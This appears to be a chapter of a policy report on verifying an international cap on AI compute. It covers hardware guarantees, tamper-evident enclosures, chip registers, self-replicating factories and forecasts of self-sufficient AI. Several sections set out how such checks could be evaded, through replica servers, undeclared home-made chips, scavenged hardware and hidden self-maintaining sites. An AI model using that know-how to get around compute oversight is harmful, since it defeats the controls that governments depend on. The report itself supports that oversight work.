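The FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee") design combines most of these devices. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip and its memory inside a protected enclosure with a second, simpler computer called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could count operations, encrypt results so that only approved devices can read them, and sign statements such as "this model took less than 10^24 FLOP" without revealing the model. If its owners agreed, it could also block forbidden work. It would stop the chip unless its firmware was updated regularly, perhaps every three months. Breaking the enclosure would erase the keys and could permanently disable the chip.

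### How soon they could be ready

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are among the least mature. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give their own estimates of the time needed.

| Device or measure | Rating by Ansari | Time needed, by Scher and Thiergart |
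|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Deployable now | Under 1 year |
| Register of chips | Near-term | Under 1 year |
| Locating chips by response time | Near-term | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | Not rated separately | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG fitted beside existing chips | Requires R&D | 2–3 years |
| FlexHEG functions built into new chips | Requires R&D | 3–5 years |

Ansari adopts an estimate of 18 months to four years for developing on-chip mechanisms and four more years for putting them into enough chips to matter. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, enough chips would have them some time between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to remain concentrated enough for governments to impose the mechanisms until about 2036 on an optimistic view, but only until about 2032 on a pessimistic one, which would make most of that range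 too late.

Scher and Thiergart's time estimates are shorter mainly because they would add a device to existing chips instead of waiting for new ones to replace them. Adding the device requires temporary physical access to every chip, so it can't be done to hidden ones. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but a year after they wrote, Ansari found that nobody had yet built either of the two leading designs and tested it against physical attack. Under an agreement signed soon, inspectors would have to rely on visits, cameras and seals, which MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work describes as possible almost immediately.

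### Evidence of tampering is not prevention

A seal can't prevent tampering by itself. Someone must return to inspect it, which may be impractical for hardware in orbit, and must be able to act if it is broken. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart say tamper-evident chips need enforcement behind them, though they rate the chips as highly feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) makes the same point about American export controls, where any check can only prompt an investigation and the agency responsible is short of money and staff.

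How often inspectors read the seals matters because forbidden training can be quick. In a monitored hall with 1,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about a month. If inspectors read the seals every 90 days, they might discover the tampering two months after the run ended, and the operator could have copied the model elsewhere by then. Petrie and Aarne would shorten the gap by having each enclosure regularly send a signal that all is well, so that a missing signal prompts a visit. They consider tamper-evident enclosures good enough for checking what an operator has done, but want tamper-responsive ones where a rule must also restrict what the operator does next.

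Inspectors are more likely to find tampering when an evader alters more chips. Suppose an operator has opened 1,000 of the 10,000 enclosures in a hall, leaving a visible mark on each one opened. An inspector who checks 30 at random will find at least one of them more than 95% of the time. If the operator has opened only 16, the inspector must check about 1,700 to have about the same chance of finding one. Random checks are therefore good at catching an operator who converts a whole data centre, but poor at catching one who diverts a few machines.

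Tamper-responsive hardware does not need an inspector to arrive in time, but its defenses have to withstand attack. People with physical access have defeated the protections of many commercial chips. Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the highest American certificate for this kind of security. No one has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM product of the same type. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

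Ansari argues that what matters is the cost of defeating each device, and that designers of governance hardware should aim for the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rather than for unbreakable devices. The IAEA combines accounts of nuclear material with visits, surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, so that a state that cheats is likely to leave evidence somewhere. For chips, Ansari wants evasion to cost companies and well-funded private groups more than compliance. States could defeat the hardware in specialist laboratories, but only one chip at a time, and doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive to be plausible. Ansari is more worried that a state could insert a weakness at the factory and compromise a whole production run.

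This is a reasonable standard for 2026, and much easier to meet than tamper-proofing, but it depends on skilled work staying scarce. Machines that could do delicate rework on circuit boards around the clock would lower the cost of each attack, and might let states attack thousands of chips instead of a few. Laboratory equipment could still limit the pace. No source gives a figure for how far the cost would have to fall to make attacks on that scale practical.

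### Repair breaks seals too

In a large data hall, a broken seal is weak evidence of tampering, because honest operators also open their machines for repairs. Cao and colleagues replaced eight parts in a year to keep 128 old GPUs running. At that rate, a hall of 10,000 GPUs would need about 625 replacements a year, or nearly two a day. Newer servers might need fewer, but an evader who wanted to alter 16 GPUs would have to open only two eight-GPU servers and could easily pass that off as maintenance.

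A smaller enclosure would avoid most of these false alarms. If it held only the GPU, just one of the eight repairs would have broken the seal, since the others replaced central processors and network cards. But Petrie and Aarne's preferred way of adding FlexHEG to existing machines is to turn the network card into the guarantee processor, and two of the eight failed parts were network cards. Putting the card inside the enclosure would mean breaking the seal to replace it, while leaving it outside would mean that repair crews routinely handle the part that is supposed to monitor the GPU.

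Another option is to include spare chips from the start and never open the enclosure. A sealed rack of 72 GPUs that each fail at a rate of 5% a year has only about a 2.5% chance of getting through the first year without a failure. An owner who wanted 72 working GPUs after five years would have to start with about 93, or 29% more. At a failure rate of 2%, the figure is about 80, or 11% more. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would normally tolerate added costs of 1% to 2%, perhaps 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from leadership. Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, so the percentage increase in total cost would be somewhat lower, but sealing whole racks for life looks affordable only if failures are rare. The chips must also be connected so that the others keep working when one fails, which is harder in Google's grid layout than in Nvidia's racks.

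That leaves certified repair. Petrie and Aarne call for maintenance rules that keep repairs from disguising tampering, but leave the details to future work. The simplest rule would forbid anyone to open an enclosure on site. Technicians would remove the whole sealed unit in front of a camera and send it to a depot under the inspectors' control. The depot would either destroy the unit or repair it and fit a new enclosure with a new key, then update the register. Inspectors would no longer have to guess why someone had opened an enclosure, because any opening outside the depot would be a violation. The operator would need spare sealed units, and would have to trust the depot not to copy the operator's secrets or plant anything in the hardware. Robots could remove the units as well as people could, but inspectors would lose the chance of a technician reporting a suspicious repair.

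Certified repair works only at monitored sites. At a hidden site nobody checks the seals, and an owner who can maintain servers will keep the chips running. Chips with an enforced licence, such as FlexHEG chips, are an exception. At a hidden site they would stop working within a few months, even if the owner could repair ordinary faults, unless someone defeated the enclosure first. The millions of chips already in use have no such enclosure.

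### Salvaged parts and borrowed identities

A serial-number label doesn't prove that a machine is genuine, because anyone can move the label to another machine. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the allegations, the men had already shipped the real servers when inspectors came, so they showed them non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether machines run, examine the stickers for signs of tampering, and check the credentials of everyone who shows them round. They also propose random return requests, in which an owner must send back a chosen chip at short notice, which would be impossible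 if the owner had removed the real chips for use elsewhere.

Attestation would have exposed the replicas immediately, because an empty box cannot sign a message. It reveals less about a working machine with new parts. The key identifies the chip, which will sign messages the same way in any server that can run it. Response times narrow the chip's location to a region but cannot distinguish two buildings in the same city. An operator could also leave a registered chip in place to respond to inspectors' queries while a faster, unregistered processor beside it did the computing.

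One approach is to tie the key that identifies a chip to its machine. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures that derive the key from the electrical properties of their own walls, so that breaking a wall destroys the key. Anyone who took the chip out would then have a processor that could not prove its identity. A second approach is to measure the server from outside, since an extra processor draws extra power and usually exchanges data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses on-chip checks alongside network taps, analogue sensors and whistleblower programmes. Together, these measures would make it hard to rebuild machines secretly inside a monitored hall.

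Tamper-evident hardware would do little to stop the salvage of hardware that was never part of such a scheme, such as old data-centre GPUs, consumer graphics cards and the computers in robots. A scavenger who knows that this hardware cannot attest to anything will collect it. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that external measurements might verify chips without built-in security, but leave open whether these measurements could cover every case.

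### Chips that never had a key

Home-made chips are the hardest case, because every form of attestation depends on a key that a trusted factory installed. Someone who makes a chip outside the system can leave out the key, the counter and the licence check. The chip also has no seal to inspect and no register entry to check it against.

The designers of these systems acknowledge that they do not stop anyone from building undeclared hardware. Petrie and colleagues write that a state able to produce chips could gradually leave a FlexHEG agreement by making chips without the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes a way to gather evidence of how a known cluster uses its compute, places the prevention of undeclared compute entirely outside its scope. The comparison with the IAEA is also weaker here because, as Ansari points out, nuclear material gives off radiation that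 detectors at a border can pick up, while chips do not. Nuclear accounts balance only if inspectors know every source of material, and chip accounts would stop balancing once there were factories the inspectors did not know about.

Regulators could respond by reversing the burden of proof. Most chip rules list the hardware they restrict and permit the rest. An allow-list would permit only hardware with a valid certificate. An inspector who found an uncertified chip would not have to work out how fast it was or what it had computed, since possessing it would be a violation. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls could use either kind of list. The switch-off rule in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues applies similar logic to known hardware.

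An allow-list could also make uncertified chips less useful. Certified machines could block data exchange with them, because guarantee processors encrypt traffic for approved recipients only. Developers could lock new models to certified hardware in the same way, so that a home-made cluster could run only models that were already public or had been trained on it. Power companies could refuse to connect a site without certificates, and suppliers could refuse to sell it parts. For anyone who depends on these services, the threat of losing them might be a stronger deterrent than any seal.

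Before such a system could work, governments would have to decide which processors require a certificate. A narrow definition would let home-made chips pass as ordinary electronics, while a broad one would cover billions of phones, cars and household appliances. Governments would also have to issue certificates for legitimate older hardware or force its owners to scrap it, and they would need a list of valid keys that rival states all trust. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each state monitoring the factories publish its own list, so that anyone could compare them.

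Companies meant to refuse service to uncertified sites must also be able to recognise them. A power company sees a customer's total demand, and 16 H100-equivalents draw roughly 16 kilowatts, about as much as two home car chargers. Home-made chips would probably be much less efficient and so easier to notice, but an owner could say the power was for a workshop or a greenhouse. Checks by network providers would be even weaker for training, because a cluster can train offline once it has its data.

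All these refusals work by withholding something the owner needs. A site that generates its own power, runs its own internal network and makes its own spare parts would lose nothing, so it could ignore the allow-list for as long as nobody found it. Officials who found it would know it was illegal, but they would have no supply to cut off and would have to go in and shut it down by force.

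## What must a machine be able to make before it can copy itself?

A site that makes its own spare parts can keep running when suppliers refuse to deal with it, but only while the machines that make the parts still work. To run indefinitely, it must also be able to replace those machines. A site that can replace everything it contains can also build a second site, so its hardware can multiply, which engineers call hardware self-replication. In software self-replication, an AI model copies its files to another computer that already exists, which doesn't increase the number of chips in the world.

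### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s. He imagined a machine floating among loose parts in a large container. Following stored instructions, it picks up a part, checks whether it is the one it needs, and throws it back if not. When it has the right parts, it joins them.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe the four components that such a machine needs:

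- a constructor, which builds any machine whose description it receives
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions
- a controller, which starts the constructor and the copier in turn
- a stored description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

The controller starts the copier, which makes a copy of the description. The controller then starts the constructor, which reads the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine receives the copy of the description and can begin the same cycle.

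The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as marks to duplicate. Following the description builds the new machine, and duplicating it gives the new machine the instructions it needs to reproduce. The description can't list itself as a part to build, because it would then have to contain a description of itself, and a description of that, without end. The machine avoids this regress by duplicating the marks without interpreting them, as a photocopier does. Biologists later found the same double use in living cells, where ribosomes read genetic information to build proteins and enzymes called DNA polymerases copy the DNA.

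If the scheme's description also includes another machine, each cycle produces that machine as a by-product, along with a copy of the original. A change to this part of the description passes to every later copy without stopping the copying. The by-product that matters for a compute cap is a computer.

Von Neumann thought that a machine above a certain level of complexity could build machines as complex as itself or more complex. This answered an old objection that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, in the way that an assembly line makes cars but cars can't make an assembly line. He thought the objection was true only of machines below that level. He proved that self-copying was possible for a mathematical version, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. The floating machine remained an informal sketch, and it had an advantage over any real machine because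 its container supplied all its parts, so it didn't have to make any.

How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends on the parts it starts with. In lectures published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann warned that choosing parts that are too large and capable defines the problem away. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, give the extreme example of a robot that needs almost no skill to "reproduce" because it only inserts a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot.

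### NASA's 100-tonne seed

In a NASA study in the summer of 1980, whose report Freitas and Gilbreath edited, a team tried to do without ready-made parts. They designed a "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, run on sunlight, and use lunar soil to make its own mass in new machinery every year. The seed would weigh 100 tonnes, draw about 1.7 megawatts and cover a disc 120 metres across.

Mining robots would dig soil around the edge of the disc and carry it to a chemical plant, which would extract metals, other elements and process chemicals. A fabrication section would turn these into parts. Assembly robots would fit the parts together, and mobile robots would install the finished machines at the edge or use them for repairs. The study estimated a mass for each subsystem.

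| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Radio beacons that help robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots, which melt soil into floor slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15–76 |
| Parts fabrication, without electronics | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6–7 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Roof of solar cells | 22 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The total leaves out the plant that would make the factory's computer chips. An appendix to the study, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates that this plant would weigh 7 tonnes and use about 20 kilowatts, based on a personal communication. That makes the chip plant, which matters most for a compute cap, the least certain item in the design. Freitas and Gilbreath call the seed a proof of principle and its numbers crude estimates.

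The appendix estimates that a 100-tonne factory would contain about a million parts, perhaps of a thousand different kinds, if an average part weighs 100 grams. To make them all in a year, a casting robot would have to prepare a mould about every 30 seconds. The team thought that four processes would cover most parts: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour in thin sheets, drawing molten rock into fibres, and cutting with lasers. To prove this, they would have needed a list of every screw, spring and gasket in the factory, which they reckoned would take tens of thousands of hours to compile. They argued instead that the four processes could make every general class of part found in ordinary machines, so the design is plausible but unproven.

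### Closure

Closure is the engineering term for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system can supply. *Are self replicating machines feasible* defines full closure as a factory's ability to make all of its components and every tool needed to make them.

Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into matter, energy and information. A factory has matter closure if it can obtain all its materials and turn them into all its parts. It has energy closure if it can power its own construction, as the lunar factory would with solar cells it had made. It has information closure if it can direct the work without outside help. The study estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory stick. Running the factory is harder than storing its plans, and the team accepted that people on Earth might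 have to run it by remote control.

The factory must also make enough of each part, fast enough to finish a copy on schedule. If each copy needs 10,000 bearings, a factory that makes one good bearing a week would need more than 190 years to make enough for one copy.

Filling a gap can also open new ones. If the factory cannot make a certain valve, the designers add a machine that can, but that machine has parts of its own, some of which may need further machines. Freitas and Zachary (1981) give the condition under which this process ends. Suppose that providing for each part adds, on average, r new parts to the design. A factory that starts with N parts then ends up with

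N + Nr + Nr² + … = N ÷ (1 − r)

parts, provided that r is less than 1. At r = 0.5 the design doubles in size, and at r = 0.9 it grows tenfold. If r is 1 or more, it never stops growing and closure is impossible.

We know r can be below 1 because the world's factories, taken together, make more factories. But that system is enormous and people run it. Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, and this is still the main uncertainty about self-replicating hardware. Freitas and Merkle point to Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and came close to making every part of a car. To copy itself, the works would also have had to make its furnaces, presses and 100 miles of railway.

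### The expensive last tenth

The NASA team did calculate one part of closure, the supply of chemical elements. For each element, they worked out how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of machinery:

soil needed = share of the element in the machinery ÷ (share in the soil × share recovered)

Lunar soil contains about 6.8% aluminium and 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the team assumed that processing recovers 93% of each element. The factory would need about 5 kilograms of soil to make each kilogram of machinery that is 30% aluminium. If the machinery also contained 1% copper, the factory would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram, because it would have to dig enough to supply the scarcest element.

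Freitas and Gilbreath report results for three lists of materials. A factory that used all 84 elements in the list drawn from American industry would need to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, while the lunar design, which used only 18 elements, would need to process 45. In all three cases, the first 90% of closure by mass took only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, and the last 10% took between ten and a thousand times as much. The team concluded that designers should either leave out rare elements or stop at 90% to 95% closure and import the rest.

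Engineers call these imports "vitamins", because people cannot make vitamin C and have to eat it. Typical vitamins are ball bearings, precision instruments and, above all, computer chips. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that plants could reach 90% to 96% closure, but those plants made other products and did not have to copy themselves. A self-replicating factory might reach a lower percentage with the same technology.

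Chips top the list because of the machinery needed to make them. Their main raw material, unlike copper, is plentiful on the Moon, where silicon makes up a fifth of the soil. But Freitas and Merkle quote an argument by an engineer named Friedman that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips. A factory that imports its chips doesn't have to copy that equipment, and the chips weigh almost nothing, so any designer who wants to keep a seed small will leave chipmaking until last.

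Friedman's ratio somewhat overstates the difficulty of chipmaking, because the equipment does not wear out after making a few ounces of chips. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a plant weighing several tons and finishing one chip a minute would produce its own weight in chips in about 24 days. One plant could therefore supply many factories, and most copies could do without their own. This matters for enforcement because a large population of self-copying factories might need only one secret chip plant.

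### Raising closure step by step

The NASA team aimed for full closure from the start, including chips. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes starting with equipment that cannot copy itself and raising closure over six generations. Each generation would build the next, and Earth would supply whatever was still missing.

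The first set of equipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metals refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid assembly robots. People on Earth operate the robots by remote control. The first machines made on the Moon use crude alloys, so they have to be two and a half times as heavy as the imported ones to be strong enough. Later generations use better materials and return to the original weight.

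| Generation | Who directs the robots | Source of electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, by remote control | Finished machines from Earth |
| 2 | People, by remote control | Electronics boxes from Earth; simple components made locally late in this stage |
| 3 | People, with trials of autonomy | 90% local, including circuit boards; chips from Earth |
| 4 | The robots, under close supervision | 95% local; work begins on machines for printing chips |
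| 5 | The robots, under loose supervision | 99% local, including chips |
| 6 | The robots, almost alone | 100% local |

The electronics in the first set weigh about 390 kilograms, or 5% of the total. A factory that imported all its electronics and made everything else would therefore have about 95% closure by mass, close to the upper end of the older estimates.

Metzger and colleagues tested this plan in a spreadsheet model under many different assumptions. If the machines worked at full speed, Earth would have to send a total of 41 tonnes, and the sixth generation would have up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. At half speed, Earth would have to send only 12 tonnes over about 20 years, but the industry would end with just 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. When the model assumed that the lunar industry never made its own chips, imports grew exponentially along with the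 industry. The team concluded that even tiny chips would become too expensive to send within a few decades.

The model supports that conclusion better than it supports the schedule. The team entered the percentages for local electronics as targets, so the model cannot show that robots would meet them. It also assumes 3D printers that make half a kilogram an hour. Commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15, though the team expected casting to make up the difference. And it relies on robots that, after another couple of decades of progress, can build chip-printing machines as easily as people do. This is hard even for people, as ASML's long list of suppliers shows. Metzger and colleagues need only much simpler chips, which helps, but the step from generation 3 to generation 5 is still the weakest in the plan.

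Metzger and colleagues expect a network of specialised sites that trade with one another, as in any economy, rather than a single self-contained factory that builds another like it. The same would apply on Earth, where an inspector looking for a complete self-copying factory might find only a foundry, a motor workshop and a warehouse, none of which could copy itself alone.

### How much a growing population must import

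Suppose that a 100-tonne factory has 96% closure by mass, so each copy needs 4 tonnes of imported parts, or vitamins. After ten doublings, one factory has become 1,024, and the 1,023 copies have used 4,092 tonnes of imports. If each copy needs only one kilogram of imported chips, the total is just over a tonne.

| Doublings | New copies | Imports at 4 tonnes each | Imports at 1 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
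| 1 | 1 | 4 tonnes | 1 kg |
| 5 | 31 | 124 tonnes | 31 kg |
| 10 | 1,023 | 4,092 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 4.2 million tonnes | 1,049 tonnes |

One kilogram per copy may be too low. If electronics made up 5% of each copy, as in Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines, a 100-tonne factory would contain about 5 tonnes of them. Importing 1% of those electronics would mean bringing in 50 kilograms per copy, or about 51 tonnes over ten doublings.

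As long as self-copying factories need imported chips, whoever controls the chips controls how many factories can be built. An owner with 100 kilograms of hidden chips, at one kilogram per copy, can build only 100 copies, however much ore and sunlight is available. If smugglers bring in another 50 kilograms a year, the owner can add 50 factories a year, which is linear rather than exponential growth. This limit holds even if a factory can make 99.999% of its own mass, because a copy missing one kilogram of chips is as idle as one missing 4 tonnes of machinery.

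The same limit applies even more directly to computing power. Factories that copy everything except chips could multiply buildings, power supplies, cooling equipment and robots, but the number of AI chips could still grow only through permitted supply or scavenging. A production cap would therefore remain effective despite a great deal of self-replication, which is a strong argument for the cap.

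But officials would have to stop a very small quantity of goods. A tonne of chips fits in a van, while moving 4,092 tonnes takes more than 150 full shipping containers. An owner could also collect the chips years in advance, before anyone suspected what they were for. Because each doubling uses about as many chips as all the earlier ones combined, seizing half the stockpile would prevent only one doubling. The owner could also scavenge chips. If each factory needed 16 AI chips to run, the million or so frontier chips that investigators might fail to trace would be enough for almost 16 doublings from a single seed.

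A cap on AI chips might not cover the chips that self-copying machines need. Motors, furnaces and 3D printers run on ordinary control chips, which are made in vast numbers and which no proposed cap counts. The robots need more capable processors, but officials who count chips by their high-bandwidth memory would miss those too. A cap could then limit the number of AI chips while factories multiplied freely, and those factories could start making AI chips as soon as someone worked out how.

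On Earth, a cap's effectiveness depends on whether the site can make or stockpile the particular parts that officials can withhold, so closure by mass is also the wrong measure. A lunar factory has to import everything it cannot make at great expense, but a factory on Earth can order bearings and lubricants from a catalogue. A factory with 60% closure that buys the rest from thousands of ordinary suppliers may therefore be harder to stop than one with 99% closure that depends on a single chipmaker.

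### Robots that build robots

The claim that robots are already building robots is decades old. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant near Lake Yamanaka in Japan, announced in 1980 by the machine tool maker Fujitsu Fanuc, where industrial robots would make other industrial robots under the supervision of 100 people. Gershenson and Čejková (2021) wrote in *Artificial life* that factories where robots construct other robots had never existed and were still science fiction. Both accounts can be true if the robots at such a plant do only part of the work.

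The NASA study offers a way to grade these claims. Freitas and Gilbreath proposed to develop a self-copying factory in four phases:

- **Phase A:** a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, gives the copy its program and switches it on. The copy must then do the same.
- **Phase B:** the robot also assembles other useful products from finished parts.
- **Phase C:** the robot receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots. It must make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
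- **Phase D:** the system starts from ores and soil.

The team expected phase C to be much harder than A or B, and D to be the hardest.

In 2026 two Chinese companies, the robot maker UBTech in Liuzhou and the carmaker XPENG, advertised factories in which robots build robots. That slogan could describe plants with very different degrees of closure, from a line where people do most of the assembly and robots carry boxes, drive screws or inspect joints, to a building with no workers that turns steel bars into robots.

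To complete phase A, the robots in such a plant would have to do all the assembly, load the software and start the new robot, which would then have to do the same job. If people still route the cables or adjust the joints, the plant has not reached phase A. However few people work there, it falls short of phase C if its motors, gears, batteries and sensors arrive finished. A factory that has made 10,000 humanoid robots has still not copied itself until those robots have built and equipped a second factory.

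A robot factory has to get its robots' advanced chips from outside, because so few companies in the world can make them. In that respect it doesn't threaten a production cap, but it could weaken other parts of a cap long before it reached phase C. Robots that can assemble robots from bought parts can probably assemble and maintain servers too, and a hidden site that used them would need fewer of the technicians investigators rely on for evidence.

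## Could an autonomous system make its own AI chips?

A factory that can copy everything except its computer chips still depends on the few companies that make them. To make its own, the factory would need machines, materials and expertise equivalent to those companies'. But its chips would not have to be as good, because enough slow chips can do the work of a few fast ones.

### From quartz to packaged processor

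Silicon is cheap and plentiful, but chips need it to be extremely pure. Refiners heat quartz with carbon to make crude silicon, turn that into a gas, distil the gas and convert it back into a solid with roughly one foreign atom in a billion. They then melt the solid, draw out a single large crystal and slice it into polished discs called wafers, usually 300 millimetres across. Any impurity or roughness can cause defects later, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The chemical plants and furnaces for this stage already run largely under automatic control, so building them without people would probably be harder than running them without people.

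Engineers design the chip on computers. Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people and take a year or longer to design a leading AI chip. This step is the easiest to automate fully because it requires no physical work. But each design suits only one manufacturing process. Designers work from files that describe what the fab can print and how its transistors behave, and a new fab would have to make and measure many test wafers before it could produce those files.

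The fab prints the design with photomasks, which work like stencils. For each layer, machines deposit a film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through the mask, develop the pattern, etch away the uncovered film and wash off the coating. Other machines implant atoms that change how well the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and clean it. The cycle repeats until the wafer carries trillions of transistors, then repeats again to add the metal wiring above them. The lithography machine that shines the light is the hardest equipment to copy. One sign of this is that ASML, which makes these machines, has 5,100 suppliers.

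An autonomous system that owned the machines would also need the right settings for each of the hundreds of steps, because small errors multiply. If a process has 500 steps and each leaves a given chip undamaged 99.9% of the time, the yield, or share of chips that work, will be about 61%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the yield will be only about one chip in 150.

Large chips suffer most. If defects land at random, the share of flawless chips is

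yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

An H100 chip measures about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of chips that size have no flaws, but with one defect per square centimetre, only 0.03% do. At that higher rate, 37% of one-square-centimetre chips would still be flawless. Chipmakers make some flawed chips usable by switching off the faulty parts, but a crude fab would do better to make many small chips.

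IAPS describes wafer fabrication as "almost fully automated". Machines carry and align the wafers and check them for defects. Engineers and technicians still supervise, maintain the equipment and improve the process, so the work left to people is the hardest to write down as instructions, such as finding out why the yield fell overnight.

High-bandwidth memory comes from separate fabs, which stack memory chips and connect them through tiny metal-filled holes in the silicon. Even CXMT, an established memory maker, gets low yields, which shows how hard this is to copy. A packaging plant then cuts up the processor wafers, tests the pieces, joins the good ones to the memory and runs the result at extreme temperatures and voltages to expose weak units. IAPS rates packaging as less complex than fabrication. Machines do the fine alignment, but packaging plants have traditionally needed more manual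 labour than fabs.

### Two forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone in early 2026 that includes all these steps. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need robots to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips, put up buildings and keep the power on. The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI could do, so an AI population that still needs people to maintain the power stations is not self-sufficient, however capable it is. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036.

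Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects it much later. In a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk* (*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*), he gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

Exceeding a compute cap requires much less than self-sufficiency. A site can buy electricity, chemicals and machine parts from an economy that people still run, and it can stop growing once it has enough chips. Lee could therefore be right about self-sufficient AI even if a cap failed decades earlier.

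Cotra also thinks very advanced AI might bypass robots and fabs by directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She is unwilling to say the probability is very low, while Lee thinks such a technology might take decades to develop. A register of chips would not list computers of this kind.

### Know-how, hands, durability and incentives

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. He argues that thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. NVIDIA's *How the World's Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026) is consistent with this. It describes a supplier in Taiwan who phones NVIDIA's head of operations at 3 a.m. with a fix for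 the latest problem.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will learn unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and experiments. Her first answer is stronger, because AI systems in working fabs could learn beside the experts for years, whereas Lee's thought experiment removes every expert overnight. Trial and error alone would be slow, because an advanced wafer spends weeks or months in the fab. A site can test single steps sooner, but it can measure their effect on finished chips only at the end.

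A secret fab started from textbooks would be in the position Lee describes. But once AI systems have learned the work in legal fabs, the know-how will be stored in a model file. An evader could then copy or steal the model instead of recruiting experienced engineers, as evaders have to do now.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about how much robots' hands limit them. Lee points out that a human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, while robots can dance more easily than they can pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that weak control software holds robots back more than weak hands do, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. Hands matter less in a fab than Lee's examples suggest, because machines already move the wafers, but they do matter for maintenance. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people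 redesigned equipment with bigger knobs, and anyone building a new fab for robots can design its equipment that way from the start.

Lee's point about durability is harder to answer. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A self-maintaining site can tolerate frequent faults if repairs take little labour. If a robot works for a week between faults and each repair takes another robot eight hours, repairs use about 5% of all robot labour. If each repair takes a week of robot labour, including making the spare parts, the robots spend all their time repairing one another.

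On incentives, Lee asks whether people are really what limits a fab's output. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, found that shortages of skilled people do limit the industry's growth, and make it unlikely that manufacturing will deliver a cumulative capacity above 10^36 FLOP by 2034. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) expected in May that chip production would limit the building of AI computing capacity for at least another year, because new factories take years to complete. Anyone who could staff a fab with machines would therefore have eager customers.

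Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that AI production relies on thousands of components from further up the supply chain, whose makers have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work too, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Lee expects companies to buy specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest, because that is cheaper. His argument is persuasive for ordinary businesses, but it applies less to someone evading hardware limits, who might pay a great deal to replace the last few workers because any of them could reveal the operation.

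### Plans and working robots

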